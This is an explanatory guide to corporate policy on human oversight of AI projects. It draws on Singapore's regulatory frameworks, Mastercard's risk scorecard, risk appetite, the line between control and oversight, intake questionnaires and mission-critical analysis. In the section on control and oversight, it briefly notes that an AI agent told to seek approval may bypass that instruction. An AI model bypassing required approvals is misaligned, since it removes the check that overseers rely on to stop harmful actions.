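# How a company sets its policy on human oversight of AI projects

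## What a company decides when it sets a policy on human oversight

A company's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) states how its staff may use AI, who decides on each use, and how much supervision each use needs. The part on human oversight covers who will check an AI system's work, when they will check it, and whether they can stop the system. Somebody at the company has to decide this before anyone switches on a system that could draft a letter, recommend whether to grant a loan, or make a payment by itself.

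A company can easily leave the power to stop a system out of its oversight policy. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. By that definition, the advisory group did not provide oversight, because it could not intervene. The EDPS also warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself produce better decisions.

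A company setting this policy is a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. It makes the decision for each AI project, which is one use of AI for one purpose in one setting. Projects are defined this narrowly because the same language model can summarise internal meetings for one team and answer customers' complaints for another, and only mistakes in the second use reach people outside the company. Even a single product can need more than one arrangement. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes the case of Suade Labs, which sells software that helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting. Interpreting the software's analysis takes expert knowledge and a wrong reading is expensive, so Suade leaves each decision to a person. For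 tuning the model, where some users prefer false alarms and others prefer misses, a person only supervises and adjusts.

Some projects involve an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions over several steps, such as changing customer records or making payments. Experts have no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the common features as some independent planning, deciding and acting towards a goal set by a user. Agents make the oversight decision harder because a reviewer can throw away a bad draft but may read an agent's log only after a payment has gone out.

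### Two levels of decision

A company makes decisions about oversight at two levels. Its leaders decide the company's principles, the minimum rules every project must meet, and who may approve what. Someone also chooses the oversight arrangement for each particular project.

In IMDA's outline, board members and senior executives set the goals for using agents, define the permitted uses, limit the agents' access to data and decide how staff escalate problems. Product teams then design each agent, including any phased roll-out. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, has a "use case owner" for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner confirms that the use is appropriate and is accountable for suitable human oversight under a firm-wide governance framework. A separate risk team advises the owner, and the specialists who use the drafts must review them.

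Leaders are badly placed to design the oversight of each project, since they rarely know what happens when, for example, a particular payroll run fails. Project teams should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because a team that wants to launch has an incentive to judge its own project harmless. Mastercard deals with this by scoring each proposed project for risk at the start, as PDPC describes. High-risk projects go to a Governance Council whose members include the chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects go straight to model development. This leaves the council more time for high-risk projects, but a project wrongly rated as low risk never reaches it.

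Even one department may need several oversight arrangements, though a single one for the whole firm would be simpler. IMDA includes the case of Dayos, an automation company whose agent receives every internal IT request. About 60% of the requests are routine, such as password resets. The agent resolves these with the person who asked, and a reviewer audits a cross-section afterwards. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

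Requiring an engineer's approval for everything the agent handles would triple the number of requests Dayos's engineers have to approve, and two-thirds of them would be routine. If Dayos let the agent close every request, the agent would change security settings without anyone checking first. Applying one intermediate level of oversight to every request wouldn't help much, because the requests differ.

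Sometimes the volume of decisions alone prevents a company from using the same oversight rule for every AI system. The ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, Grab would need more than 800 people reviewing at all times to catch mistakes that seldom endanger anyone. It lets the system allocate trips without human review and monitors the model's performance.

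A strict approval rule is not always the safer choice. People who approve requests all day grow tired of alerts and start to trust the system too readily (automation bias). IMDA warns of both problems. If a firm requires approval for every password reset, its engineers may get used to clicking "approve" and do the same for security changes.

### How much risk to accept

In IMDA's usage, risk depends on how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the result would be. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation's leaders have agreed to accept. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Risk appetite is part of the company-wide stance, while residual risk is specific to a project, and whoever approves the project has to compare the two.

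Suppose a company wants an agent to pay 10,000 supplier invoices a month. It requires a person's approval for any payment above $500 and lets the agent make the smaller ones. If one invoice in a thousand still goes wrong, at an average cost of $200, the residual risk is about ten errors and $2,000 a month. To judge whether this is acceptable, the project team needs to know what the leadership has said it will tolerate, and must also consider the kind of loss. Few companies would treat this risk the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing $2.4 million, though both average $24,000 a year.

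PDPC presents its method for choosing the level of human involvement as a way for a company to set its risk appetite. It advises companies to start with a project's commercial purpose (lower costs, say, or more consistent decisions) and weigh that against the risks, guided by the company's own values. If a project departs from those values, PDPC wants the company to do so consciously and record why. IMDA adds that some risk will remain however carefully a company chooses its uses of AI and limits its agents. So if leaders don't state how much risk they will accept, they leave each project team to decide for itself.

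### Control and oversight are different promises

Regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them by timing and purpose. Control acts before or during a system's operation, through technical limits or people, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, to detect and repair failures and make future ones less likely. For example, a spending limit that an agent cannot exceed is control, while a monthly review of its spending is oversight.

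A company that expects oversight to prevent something also needs a form of control, as Manheim and Homewood point out. For example, an alarm that flags an odd payment prevents nothing unless somebody can then block the payment.

A company that confuses preventing mistakes with finding them afterwards ends up promising the first and delivering the second. For example, its policy might commit staff to "oversee all emails" from a sales agent, when in practice a manager reads the log on Fridays. The manager may spot a wrong price and apologise, but the customer has had that price since Tuesday. Checking afterwards can still be good enough if the company can undo the mistake at a cost it can bear. Banks, for instance, discover some fraud only after the transaction but in time to reverse it. A weekly check is not enough when the mistake could be deleting a database with no backup, because the company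 could not recover the data.

Involving the reviewer earlier does not always solve the problem. If harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react, the person assigned to oversee the system has no control over it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers govern it with limits set in advance. Oversight can also fail because the reviewer cannot understand what is happening. When a language model changes the code of a complex system, even the developers who work on that system often cannot foresee the effects, so watching the changes achieves little, though automated tests may still catch errors. For these reasons, Manheim and Homewood do not accept a claim that there is a "human in the loop" as evidence of meaningful supervision. They want an argument, for each risk, that the chosen method is enough.

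Limits set in advance cover only what somebody thought of, so where they are incomplete, people have to stay involved while the system runs. Some projects need neither control nor oversight from the deployer. Manheim and Homewood tentatively give the example of a text-adventure game whose underlying models already have their own safeguards. They recommend that a company say openly that it has chosen no supervision and explain why, since it is easy to call an application harmless without having thought about it.

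The EDPS definition of human oversight includes the ability to step in before an output takes effect, which Manheim and Homewood would class as control. A company can use this wider definition without misleading anyone if it states, for each project, whether the reviewer acts before or after the output takes effect and exactly what the reviewer can block. How the company enforces the block also matters. For OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, IMDA recommends building the approval requirement into the system wherever possible. An agent that is only instructed to get approval first may bypass the instruction or lose track of it.

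### How the question reached company management

Singapore's PDPC gave companies early guidance on this decision. It released the first edition of its voluntary framework on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019), a PDPC notice, invited organisations to try the measures and comment by 30 June. In the second edition, released on 21 January 2020, PDPC renamed the chapter "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" so that its title referred to determining "the level of human involvement". PDPC called the participation of top management and the board crucial, and listed choosing this level among the responsibilities that a company should allocate to suitable staff or departments. The framework was not meant for companies that simply update off-the-shelf software that now includes AI.

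Singapore's minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. It builds on the 2020 framework and covers agents that a company buys as well as those it builds, according to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, with feedback from more than 60 companies. An agent may take many steps for every task, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. It advises companies to choose the points at which an agent must stop for approval, above all before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the approvals still work. Teo thought it too early to settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes, but companies must still assign internal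 responsibility for their agents, as The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reported. On 7 October 2026, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks again. A week later IMDA announced a guide to testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

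### The order of the decisions

A company makes these decisions in order for each project, because most of them depend on the one before. It first asks what the system will do, what data it will use, and what happens when it gets something wrong. The answers let the company rate how critical the project is, including whether it is mission critical, meaning that its failure would stop or seriously damage an activity the company cannot do without. The company can then choose how much human oversight to require, from a person approving every output to a system that nobody can override.

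Next, the company checks whether the law allows the position it has chosen, before building a workflow around it. It then tests whether its reviewers catch the system's errors. If they miss too many, the company has to choose another position or narrow what the system may do. Finally, it records the arrangement, the reasons for it and who approved it, so that whoever inherits the project can tell whether the reasons still hold.

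## The questions to answer before an AI project is approved

Before a company can choose an oversight arrangement for a project, it needs facts that usually no single person has. An engineer knows which databases the system can write to, while the head of department knows how long the work could wait if the system broke. The company can use a questionnaire to collect these facts before anyone signs a contract or starts building, while the project is still easy to drop.

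The table lists eleven questions in an order that a company can work through. The answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if ordinary software would do the job, nobody needs to investigate an AI supplier.

| Question | Who answers | Decision that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the project for, and what benefit does the company expect? | Project owner | Whether to go ahead, and later whether to continue |
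| 2. Would ordinary software with fixed rules do the job? | An engineer from outside the project team | Whether to use AI at all |
| 3. Whom does the system affect, and how? | Project owner, with staff who deal with those people | How thorough the assessment must be; which laws apply |
| 4. What data does the system read? | The managers responsible for the data, with the privacy officer | Which data to withhold; which laws apply |
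| 5. What can the system change, send or pay? | The engineer who sets its permissions | Where the system must stop for a person's approval |
| 6. What does a wrong output cost, and can the company undo it? | The staff who correct such errors today, with finance | Whether a person checks before or after the output takes effect |
| 7. How much does the company depend on the activity? | Head of the department that runs it | Whether the project is mission critical |
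| 8. Who supplies the system, and what do they disclose? | Purchasing and IT security | Whether to buy, and how much to test |
| 9. Who is accountable? | A senior manager, who names one person | Who can stop the system |
| 10. How would anyone notice a failure? | Project owner and engineer | What to monitor and how often |
| 11. What happens if the company switches the system off? | The staff who would take the work back | What fallback to keep ready |

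Suppose a household appliance retailer wants an AI agent to decide refund requests and pay the refunds. It receives 4,000 requests a month, and its staff spend about six minutes on each.

### Purpose, and whether the project needs AI

"Improve customer service" is too vague a statement of purpose, because nobody could show that the project had failed. The retailer could write that it wants to answer requests within one day, down from four, and to get no more than 2% of them wrong, which is its staff's present error rate. It could then test the agent against these figures, and would have grounds for ending the project if the agent fell short. The self-assessment in the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which the Forum developed with Singapore's regulators, includes comparing the expected benefits with the cost of running the system responsibly.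 For the retailer, that cost would include the staff time spent checking refunds.

Some of the work may not need AI. Say 2,500 of the monthly requests concern unopened goods that customers return within 30 days. An ordinary program can approve those consistently with one rule. AI is useful only for the other 1,500, in which customers describe a fault in their own words or attach a photograph. PDPC advises companies to consider alternatives to AI where the cost of using AI ethically exceeds the expected benefit.

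A project that uses only fixed rules can also fall outside AI governance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. The draft would not count tools as AI if their outputs rest solely on predefined rules, according to *Singapore*, a note on the proposal by the law firm Baker McKenzie. An engineer from outside the project team should judge whether fixed rules are enough, since a team that set out to build an agent has little reason to look for a simpler solution.

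### People, data and permissions

The answer to the question of whom the system affects needs to be more specific than "customers". Suppose the agent gets 30 of the 1,500 requests wrong each month, or 2%, and so meets its target. If 150 of the requests come from people writing in a second language, and half the errors fall on them, their error rate is 10%, against about 1% for everyone else. The retailer would miss this if it looked only at the overall error rate. PDPC warns that some risks appear only at the level of a group, and gives the example of a stock-recommendation algorithm that makes a market more volatile because so many investors follow it at once.

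It also matters who bears the consequences of a mistake. Learning for Sustainability's *Developing an organisational AI policy* separates small organisations' uses of AI by whether an error mainly affects the person using the tool or someone else. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a washing machine, the customer loses the purchase price despite having had no say in the choice of tool, whereas an employee who gets a clumsy draft email from a chatbot loses a few minutes.

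A usable answer to the data question lists each source and the person responsible for it. The ten questions in *AI governance* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), cover whether the input data is complete, accurate, tested for bias and traceable to its source, owner and validation date. Learning for Sustainability adds the questions of what the organisation told people when it collected their material and whether they consented to this use. The retailer's customers sent photographs to prove that a fridge was broken. If the supplier keeps those photographs to train its own models, the retailer may have to withhold them or change supplier.

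The company should check the system's actual settings to see what it can change, send or pay, because its permissions may go beyond what the project owner says it is meant to do. For instance, an agent that logs in through the same account as the customer-service staff may also be able to cancel orders and edit addresses. Before anyone discusses supervision, the engineer should list every action the account allows, with any limits, and remove any permissions the project does not need.

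### Errors, dependence and suppliers

The retailer needs to estimate the cost of wrong outputs in both an ordinary month and a bad one. Suppose that in an ordinary month the agent wrongly pays 20 refunds averaging $80, which costs $1,600, and wrongly refuses ten others. The retailer can rarely recover the payments. It can reverse the refusals, but only for customers who complain, so in practice it will correct only some of them.

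In a bad month, the software could repeat one mistake until someone notices. Staff now refuse 300 of the 1,500 harder requests. If a faulty update made the agent approve everything, the retailer would lose about $800 a day, or $24,000 if the accounts department found out only at the end of the month. The company should therefore ask what each error would cost, how many could occur before anyone reacts, and what share it could undo.

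The head of department should explain how much the company depends on the activity by saying how long it could manage without it and what would stop after that. A retailer can probably delay refunds by a week, but it could not stop taking payments for that long, even though the same model might run both.

A company also needs these answers for systems it buys. The final guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 keep financial institutions accountable for AI built by third parties. Before adopting such a tool, institutions should check how transparent and explainable the model is and what contingency plans exist for unexpected behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. MAS expects an institution that cannot bring the risk within its risk appetite to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, as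 The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reported.

A supplier may refuse to say how its model works. In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed that institutions test a bought system on their own data and do extra testing where the supplier discloses too little, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. MAS also proposed that contracts include audit rights and require the supplier to notify the customer when it introduces AI. Notification matters because AI commonly enters a company through an update to software the company already owns, and staff won't fill in a questionnaire for an update they don't know about.

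### Accountability, detection and switching off

The answer to the question about accountability needs to be one person's name. If the answer is a team, such as customer service, each member can assume that a colleague is watching the system. The named person should have the authority to stop the system without asking the people who want it to continue, and should have a deputy to cover holidays.

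To detect problems, the company needs a measure, a threshold and someone who receives the alert. ICAEW warns that AI models can deteriorate without anyone noticing. The Forum's guide suggests performance indicators with alerts to staff, and tracking whether a system's incoming data has drifted from its training data. The refund agent's approval rate would be an easy indicator to track. Staff approve 80% of the harder requests, so someone should investigate a day at 100%. This check would catch the faulty update in the bad month, but not the uneven errors against people writing in a second language. Wrong refusals and wrong payments can leave the overall rate unchanged, so a person needs to reread a sample of cases to find those errors.

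Switching the agent off would return 1,500 requests a month to the staff. At six minutes each, that is 150 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the retailer has cut that job, the accountable person has the authority to stop the agent but no practical way to use it. A usable answer therefore includes who would do the work and how long they could keep it up. The Forum's guide treats a business continuity plan as part of judging whether a system fails gracefully.

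### What published question sets cover

ICAEW's first six questions are about the company as a whole: its AI strategy and policy, proportionate risk management, the points at which people intervene, monitoring, and staff skills. A company could answer yes to all six without knowing anything about a particular system, such as its refund agent. The other four are for higher-risk systems and cover whether the company can explain the system's decisions in business terms, the quality of the input data, cyber security, and procedures for reporting and handling serious failures. ICAEW intends the questions as a prompt for organisations starting out and says they do not replace formal governance.

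Of the 64 questions in Singapore's guide, 32 cover operations, and 21 of those concern data. This emphasis suits a company that trains its own model better than one that buys a finished product. The Forum advises organisations not to attempt every practice in the guide, because many will not apply.

Both sets of questions tie the amount of governance and human involvement to the risk, and both cover data quality, clear responsibilities and monitoring after launch. Neither includes a direct question on whether fixed rules would work instead of AI, although the Forum suggests considering whether AI can address the problem at all. Neither has a question covering everything a system is allowed to change or send. ICAEW mentions agents only under cyber security, and the Singapore guide, from January 2020, covers access to data but not permission to act.

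None of ICAEW's ten questions covers reversibility. The Singapore guide includes it as something to disclose to the people affected, after the company has made its choice. PDPC's accompanying framework is better because it lists reversibility and the chance to obtain redress among the factors for choosing the level of human involvement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses similar questions in the "Map" function of its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Map lists outcomes for an organisation to reach, such as understanding the system's context, its expected benefits and costs, the risks from third-party components and the likely effects on people. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed. The institute leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so a company that adopts Map still has to write a rule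 for deciding, based on its findings, whether a project goes ahead.

### Sorting projects into routes

Based on the answers, the company refuses the project, puts it through a simpler process with a few standing rules, or gives it a full assessment.

A company should be able to refuse a project early and for simple reasons, such as that the use is banned, the purpose can't be measured, or nobody is willing to be accountable. The Forum's guide describes lists of permitted and forbidden uses that let departments decide for themselves. Applications likely to cause overall harm or direct injury would be forbidden. Such lists are quick to apply but cover only the uses anticipated when they were written. In the guide, a centralised company sends anything that is not low risk, or that could be contentious, to senior management or an ethics committee.

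MAS's October 2026 guidelines give the clearest published account of the light route. Basic policies are enough where poor performance by the AI is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or other stakeholders. The Straits Times lists drafting and proofreading emails, summarising notes of internal meetings and designing marketing materials as examples. One such basic policy is a ban on entering confidential or client information. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls, because an error may unfairly deny someone a loan or cover.

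The guidelines apply only to financial institutions, which have until October 2027 to set up an inventory of their AI and a way of assessing its risks, and until October 2028 for fuller testing, monitoring and human control. Other companies can still use the test, but they should apply it to each use of AI rather than to the software, because the examples are safe only in their ordinary form. A mistake in a summary of a weekly sales meeting may do little harm, but if the same software summarizes a disciplinary hearing, a mistake could lead to an employee losing their job.

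If a company scores the answers, averaging is a bad way to combine them. Suppose each of the eleven answers gets a score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). A project that can make payments nobody can recover might score 5 on that answer and 1 on the other ten. Its average would be less than 1.4, so it would look trivial. It is safer to let the worst answer on harm set the route. The refund agent would then get a full assessment because it pays out money and refuses customers, however good its data is.

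### How Mastercard does it

Mastercard has run a system of this kind since 2019. In the version PDPC described in 2020, the first risk score depended on whether the project fitted the company's initiatives, the types and sources of data, and the effect of the AI's decisions on individuals. Staff also looked for ways to reduce the risk. If a project still went to the Governance Council as high risk, the data and privacy officers checked that the data suited the purpose, the purpose was ethical, and the company had sufficiently reduced the potential harms.

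Mastercard was still using the same basic design in late 2025, when Derek Ho, a deputy chief privacy officer, said in an interview that the company puts its AI uses through a scorecard, chooses controls to match and escalates high-risk uses to its governance councils. The programme evaluates every AI system that Mastercard builds or buys, according to The Asian Banker's *Mastercard embeds AI governance to support production-grade financial systems*. The product owner completes the scorecard before anyone builds the system or signs a contract, and has to state whether the system has the agency to make decisions. John Hearty, who leads AI governance at Mastercard, told Dataversity that when an answer leaves doubt about whether a risk is present, his rule is to treat it as present.

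The approval process sometimes stops projects. Işık (2023) reports in *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* that Mastercard withdrew from deals to buy start-ups with potentially useful AI because of governance concerns. In another case, Mastercard had already bought a business that used AI to speed up dispute resolution. It decided not to merge that business's data with its own, so that other systems could not use the combined data to identify individual consumers. Approving a project with a limit like this is often more useful than simply approving or rejecting it.

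These accounts rely heavily on Mastercard's own executives, and they include no figures on how many projects the company refuses or how often a low-rated project later causes harm. They are good evidence that a large company can keep such a system going, but they don't show that the scores are right.

### When the applicant fills in the form

The people who know most about a project usually want it approved. Even without lying, they may write "customers can always complain" where a more detached person would have checked how many do. If that answer earns the project a low risk rating, the project may not be reviewed again.

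One remedy is to have someone else check the answers. The Forum's guide suggests a separate validation team, but under that arrangement the project's overseers and the validators can only do more testing, and neither group can end a project on its own. A company that copies this needs somebody senior who can refuse approval. The reviewer should also not report to the manager whose budget depends on the launch.

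Independent reviewers are scarce, so the company should also require evidence that the applicant did not write. For the refund agent, this could be a printout of the account's permissions, the results of a trial on 500 old requests and the supplier's contract. Where evidence is missing, the company can apply Hearty's rule and score the answer as high risk, which gives the applicant a reason to find the missing evidence.

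Spot checks of low ratings can catch projects that both remedies miss, but a small sample can falsely reassure. Suppose 200 projects take the light route in a year, and ten of them should have had a full assessment. If a reviewer rescores 20 at random, the chance of finding none of the ten is about one in three. With 50, it falls to about one in twenty. A company that can do only 20 checks should choose some deliberately, starting with projects that affect customers or can act without approval, and pick the rest at random so that no team can be sure of avoiding a check.

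All of this takes time. In The CFO's *How Mastercard’s finance engine operationalized AI governance* (2026), Hearty warned that if governance became a slow exercise in ticking boxes, it would hold back innovation or staff would bypass it entirely. The concern is real at Mastercard, where the number of systems needing assessment was growing by 60% a year by 2024, and where the framework can take over a year to implement for new products and services, as Işık found. A company can make staff less tempted to bypass the process by asking only a few questions at first. Questions 3 to 6 are enough to identify most harmless uses, and an employee who wants help with proofreading can answer them in ten minutes.

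For some projects, nobody will fill in the form. Learning for Sustainability observes that AI use often begins before an organisation has any guidance, when one person tries a tool and others follow. Ho said Mastercard has an inventory of its AI systems because nobody can manage the risk of a system they don't know exists. A company can look for unreported uses in its expense claims and software logs, and it will learn more if staff can report a tool they already use without being punished for using it before it was approved.

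## Deciding whether a project is mission critical

A mission-critical project supports an activity the company cannot do without. To test for this, the company can write down what would stop if the AI system failed for an hour, a day or a week, and whether people could do the work instead. It should repeat the exercise for a system that keeps running but gives wrong outputs, because people may not notice that kind of failure for some time.

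Suppose the appliance retailer also uses AI to plan its delivery vans' routes. If the system fails for an hour, it matters little as long as the drivers already have their routes. After a day, 600 customers have waited at home for deliveries that never came. Within a week, the warehouse is full and lorries bringing new stock cannot unload. By contrast, if the AI that writes the retailer's product descriptions fails for a week, a few new products go on sale with the manufacturer's text.

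Few department heads would call their own work nonessential, so the company needs a method that relies on more than their opinion.

### Business impact analysis

Continuity planners use business impact analysis to work out how the damage from an interruption grows over time. It has four steps:

1. List the company's activities, such as delivering goods, rather than its software.
2. Find what each activity depends on, including staff, data, suppliers and any AI system.
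3. Set the longest interruption the company could tolerate.
4. Compare that limit with the time needed to get the AI system working again.

The company should base the limit on something it can measure. The retailer's warehouse has room for 900 undelivered appliances, and 600 normally leave each day, so without deliveries it would fill up in a day and a half. The company should estimate the recovery time from past outages or a test. A supplier's promise of 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of outage a year, but the company can't tell from it how long the worst outage could last.

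| Activity | What the AI does | Longest tolerable interruption | Time to restore the AI | Mission critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking online payments | Scores each order for fraud | 2 hours | 8 hours | Yes |
| Delivering goods | Plans the van routes | 36 hours | 3 days | Yes |
| Refunding customers | Decides the harder requests | 7 days | 2 days | No |
| Describing products | Drafts the text | 30 days | 2 days | No |

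These ratings assume that nobody takes over the AI's work. If the retailer counted its staff as a fallback when rating projects, route planning might not be rated mission critical, and then nobody would have to keep the staff ready to take over. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines that MAS issued in November 2025 covered both inherent risk (the risk before safeguards) and residual risk (the risk that remains after them). A company can base the mission-critical label on the inherent rating and use the residual rating to decide whether to go ahead with the project.

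For wrong outputs, the company has to add the time it takes to notice the problem to the time it takes to restore the system. The retailer can restore its refund agent in two days, within the limit of seven. But suppose the agent starts refusing valid claims and the retailer realises only on the sixth day, when complaints pile up. The first customers will have waited eight days. If someone checks the approval rate every day, the wait falls to about three days. The "No" in the table is therefore correct only if the retailer keeps up the daily check.

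Correcting the consequences of an error can take longer than repairing the system. In an example from IMDA, a supply chain agent invents a stock figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. The company then has to cancel or replace those orders as well as fix the agent.

Analysing projects one at a time can also hide a shared weakness. The retailer's refund agent, customer chat and product descriptions might all run on the same supplier's model, so one outage would stop all three. The fallback plans for refunds and chat might also rely on the same ten employees. MAS reviewed how banks manage AI, and its *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024) reports that a few used their AI inventories to track combined risks and dependencies between systems. A smaller company could sort its list of projects by supplier and add up the staff hours that the fallback plans require.

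### Definitions in regulation and case law

Since March 2022, UK financial regulators have required firms to identify their "important business services". Under the Financial Conduct Authority's definition, a service to clients is important if disrupting it could cause them intolerable harm, or threaten the UK financial system or the orderly operation of markets. The firm must set an impact tolerance for each one, which is the most disruption it could tolerate, measured at least partly in time. Setting this tolerance is similar to the third step of a business impact analysis, except that the firm must consider harm to its clients as well as its own losses.

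The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, calls a function "critical or important" if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if a stoppage or defective performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with its authorisation or with financial services law. The word "defective" is useful for AI because a model can produce bad answers without causing an outage. The Act also requires a business impact analysis.

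The term "mission critical" matters in lawsuits against directors in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It let a shareholder's suit proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. In 2021 the state's Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed over aircraft safety at Boeing, after two fatal crashes.

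The label "mission critical" does not make directors liable for every failure. When shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued over a large cyber attack, the Court of Chancery accepted in 2022 that cyber security was mission critical for the company, but dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not alleged facts from which it could infer that the directors had acted in bad faith.

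None of these three cases concerned AI, and the Delaware courts were judging whether directors had tried to monitor a central risk, not how long an activity can be delayed. A company could still conclude that its board should receive regular reports on any AI project that its own records describe as mission critical. Directors who never asked for such reports would find that hard to explain after a serious failure.

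For most companies, the business impact analysis is the best starting point because it produces a time limit they can test. Financial firms also have to apply the regulators' definitions, which may include activities that the firms themselves could manage without for a while.

### Importance to the firm and seriousness for people

Suppose a company hires 40 people a year and uses AI to screen 3,000 applicants. If the system went down for a week, recruitment would run a week late, so the project isn't mission critical. But an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects may miss out on a job, and will probably never find out why.

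The definitions from financial regulation and Delaware law would usually not cover this harm. Applicants are not the firm's clients, and a few bad rejections are unlikely to impair its finances or become a central concern for its board. The company therefore needs a separate rating for how seriously the system could affect people, taking into account what they could lose, how many could be affected and whether they can contest the result.

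The ratings require different safeguards. A project that is important to the firm needs a way to keep the activity going when the AI stops. A backup doesn't help the rejected applicant, who is harmed while the system is running normally. It might help to have a recruiter read the application before the rejection goes out and to let the applicant ask for a second look.

They also affect how readily the company can switch the system off. If someone suspects that the screening tool is rejecting qualified people, the company can stop it that afternoon and lose little. Stopping the route planner over a similar suspicion could leave hundreds of customers without deliveries, so the retailer needs an alternative ready. Some projects, such as a lender's credit model, rate highly on both counts. The lender may be unable to process applications without the model, and a wrong refusal can cause someone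 to lose a home.

If a company combines the ratings into a single score, staff can see that a project is "high risk" but not what to do about it. They might spend money on backup servers for the screening tool while nobody checks the rejections.

### The three dimensions that Singapore proposed

MAS's proposal for rating AI did combine them. In its November 2025 consultation, it proposed that financial institutions rate their uses of AI by impact, complexity and reliance, according to the announcement published by Mondo Visione. The dimensions came from existing practice. Most of the banks MAS had reviewed in 2024 already used factors that fell into these groups, and the *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* explains what each covered:

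- Impact meant the financial, operational, regulatory or reputational effect on the bank, its customers or other stakeholders. A few banks wrote separate definitions for each business function to make this clearer.
- Complexity came from the nature of the model or system, or from the novelty of using AI in that area.
- Reliance depended on how much autonomy the bank gave the AI and whether people were involved as a safeguard.

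A company can adopt the impact dimension if it scores the impact on the company separately from the impact on the people affected.

Complexity drew the strongest objections. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, told MAS that most of its members opposed using it as a main factor in the rating. A simple model that affects clients may be riskier than a complicated internal tool. The association also warned that if every AI agent counts as complex, the score won't distinguish between them. It suggested letting complexity adjust a rating but not decide it.

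ASIFMA's members have a sound argument for giving complexity less weight, though doing so would also reduce their compliance work. Complexity mainly affects how likely a system is to fail and how hard the fault is to find, and has little bearing on how much the failure would matter. IMDA makes the same distinction in its framework for agents, treating system complexity as a factor in likelihood, and the number and criticality of the business processes an agent supports as factors in impact.

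Complexity should count in the mission-critical test only where it lengthens the recovery time. It is a more useful criterion when the company chooses a model. Most of the banks in MAS's review required developers to justify a complex model over a simpler one, and some also made them build the simpler model to show how much performance the complex one added.

The final guidelines of October 2026 still expect institutions to assess how material their AI risks are, according to Lianhe Zaobao's Chinese-language report *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. The Straits Times gives two examples of factors in that assessment, the potential consequences of poor performance and the extent of the AI's autonomy. These correspond to impact and to part of reliance. Because they are only examples, complexity may still be a factor, but it is no longer a prominent one.

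### How reliance grows unnoticed

The banks' measure of reliance can understate the effect of an outage. If a person approves every route the AI plans, the project would score low on reliance, because the AI has little autonomy. But if that person no longer knows how to plan a route, deliveries will stop if the AI fails. A company should therefore record the system's autonomy separately from how much of the work people could still do without it.

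The amount of work people can do without the AI tends to fall after launch. When the retailer introduced its route planner, it had six employees who could each plan 80 deliveries a day by hand, or 480 in total. During an outage, the backlog would have grown by 120 deliveries a day, and the warehouse would have filled up in seven and a half days. The AI takes three days to restore, so the fallback was more than adequate.

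Two years later, three of the planners have left. The others handle only unusual deliveries and are out of practice, so they manage 50 a day each. If the AI went down now, the backlog would grow by 450 deliveries a day and fill the warehouse in two days, a day before the AI came back. The AI has not changed and nothing has gone wrong, so the retailer has had no obvious reason to review the AI's rating. It may even have bought the system to save on planners' wages.

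IMDA added material on this problem to version 1.5 of its framework, including how the loss of staff's practical skills can affect business continuity. The retailer could slow the loss by having each planner do one day's routes by hand every fortnight. It would also need more planning capacity, because the warehouse can last three days only if staff plan at least 300 deliveries a day, double what they can manage now.

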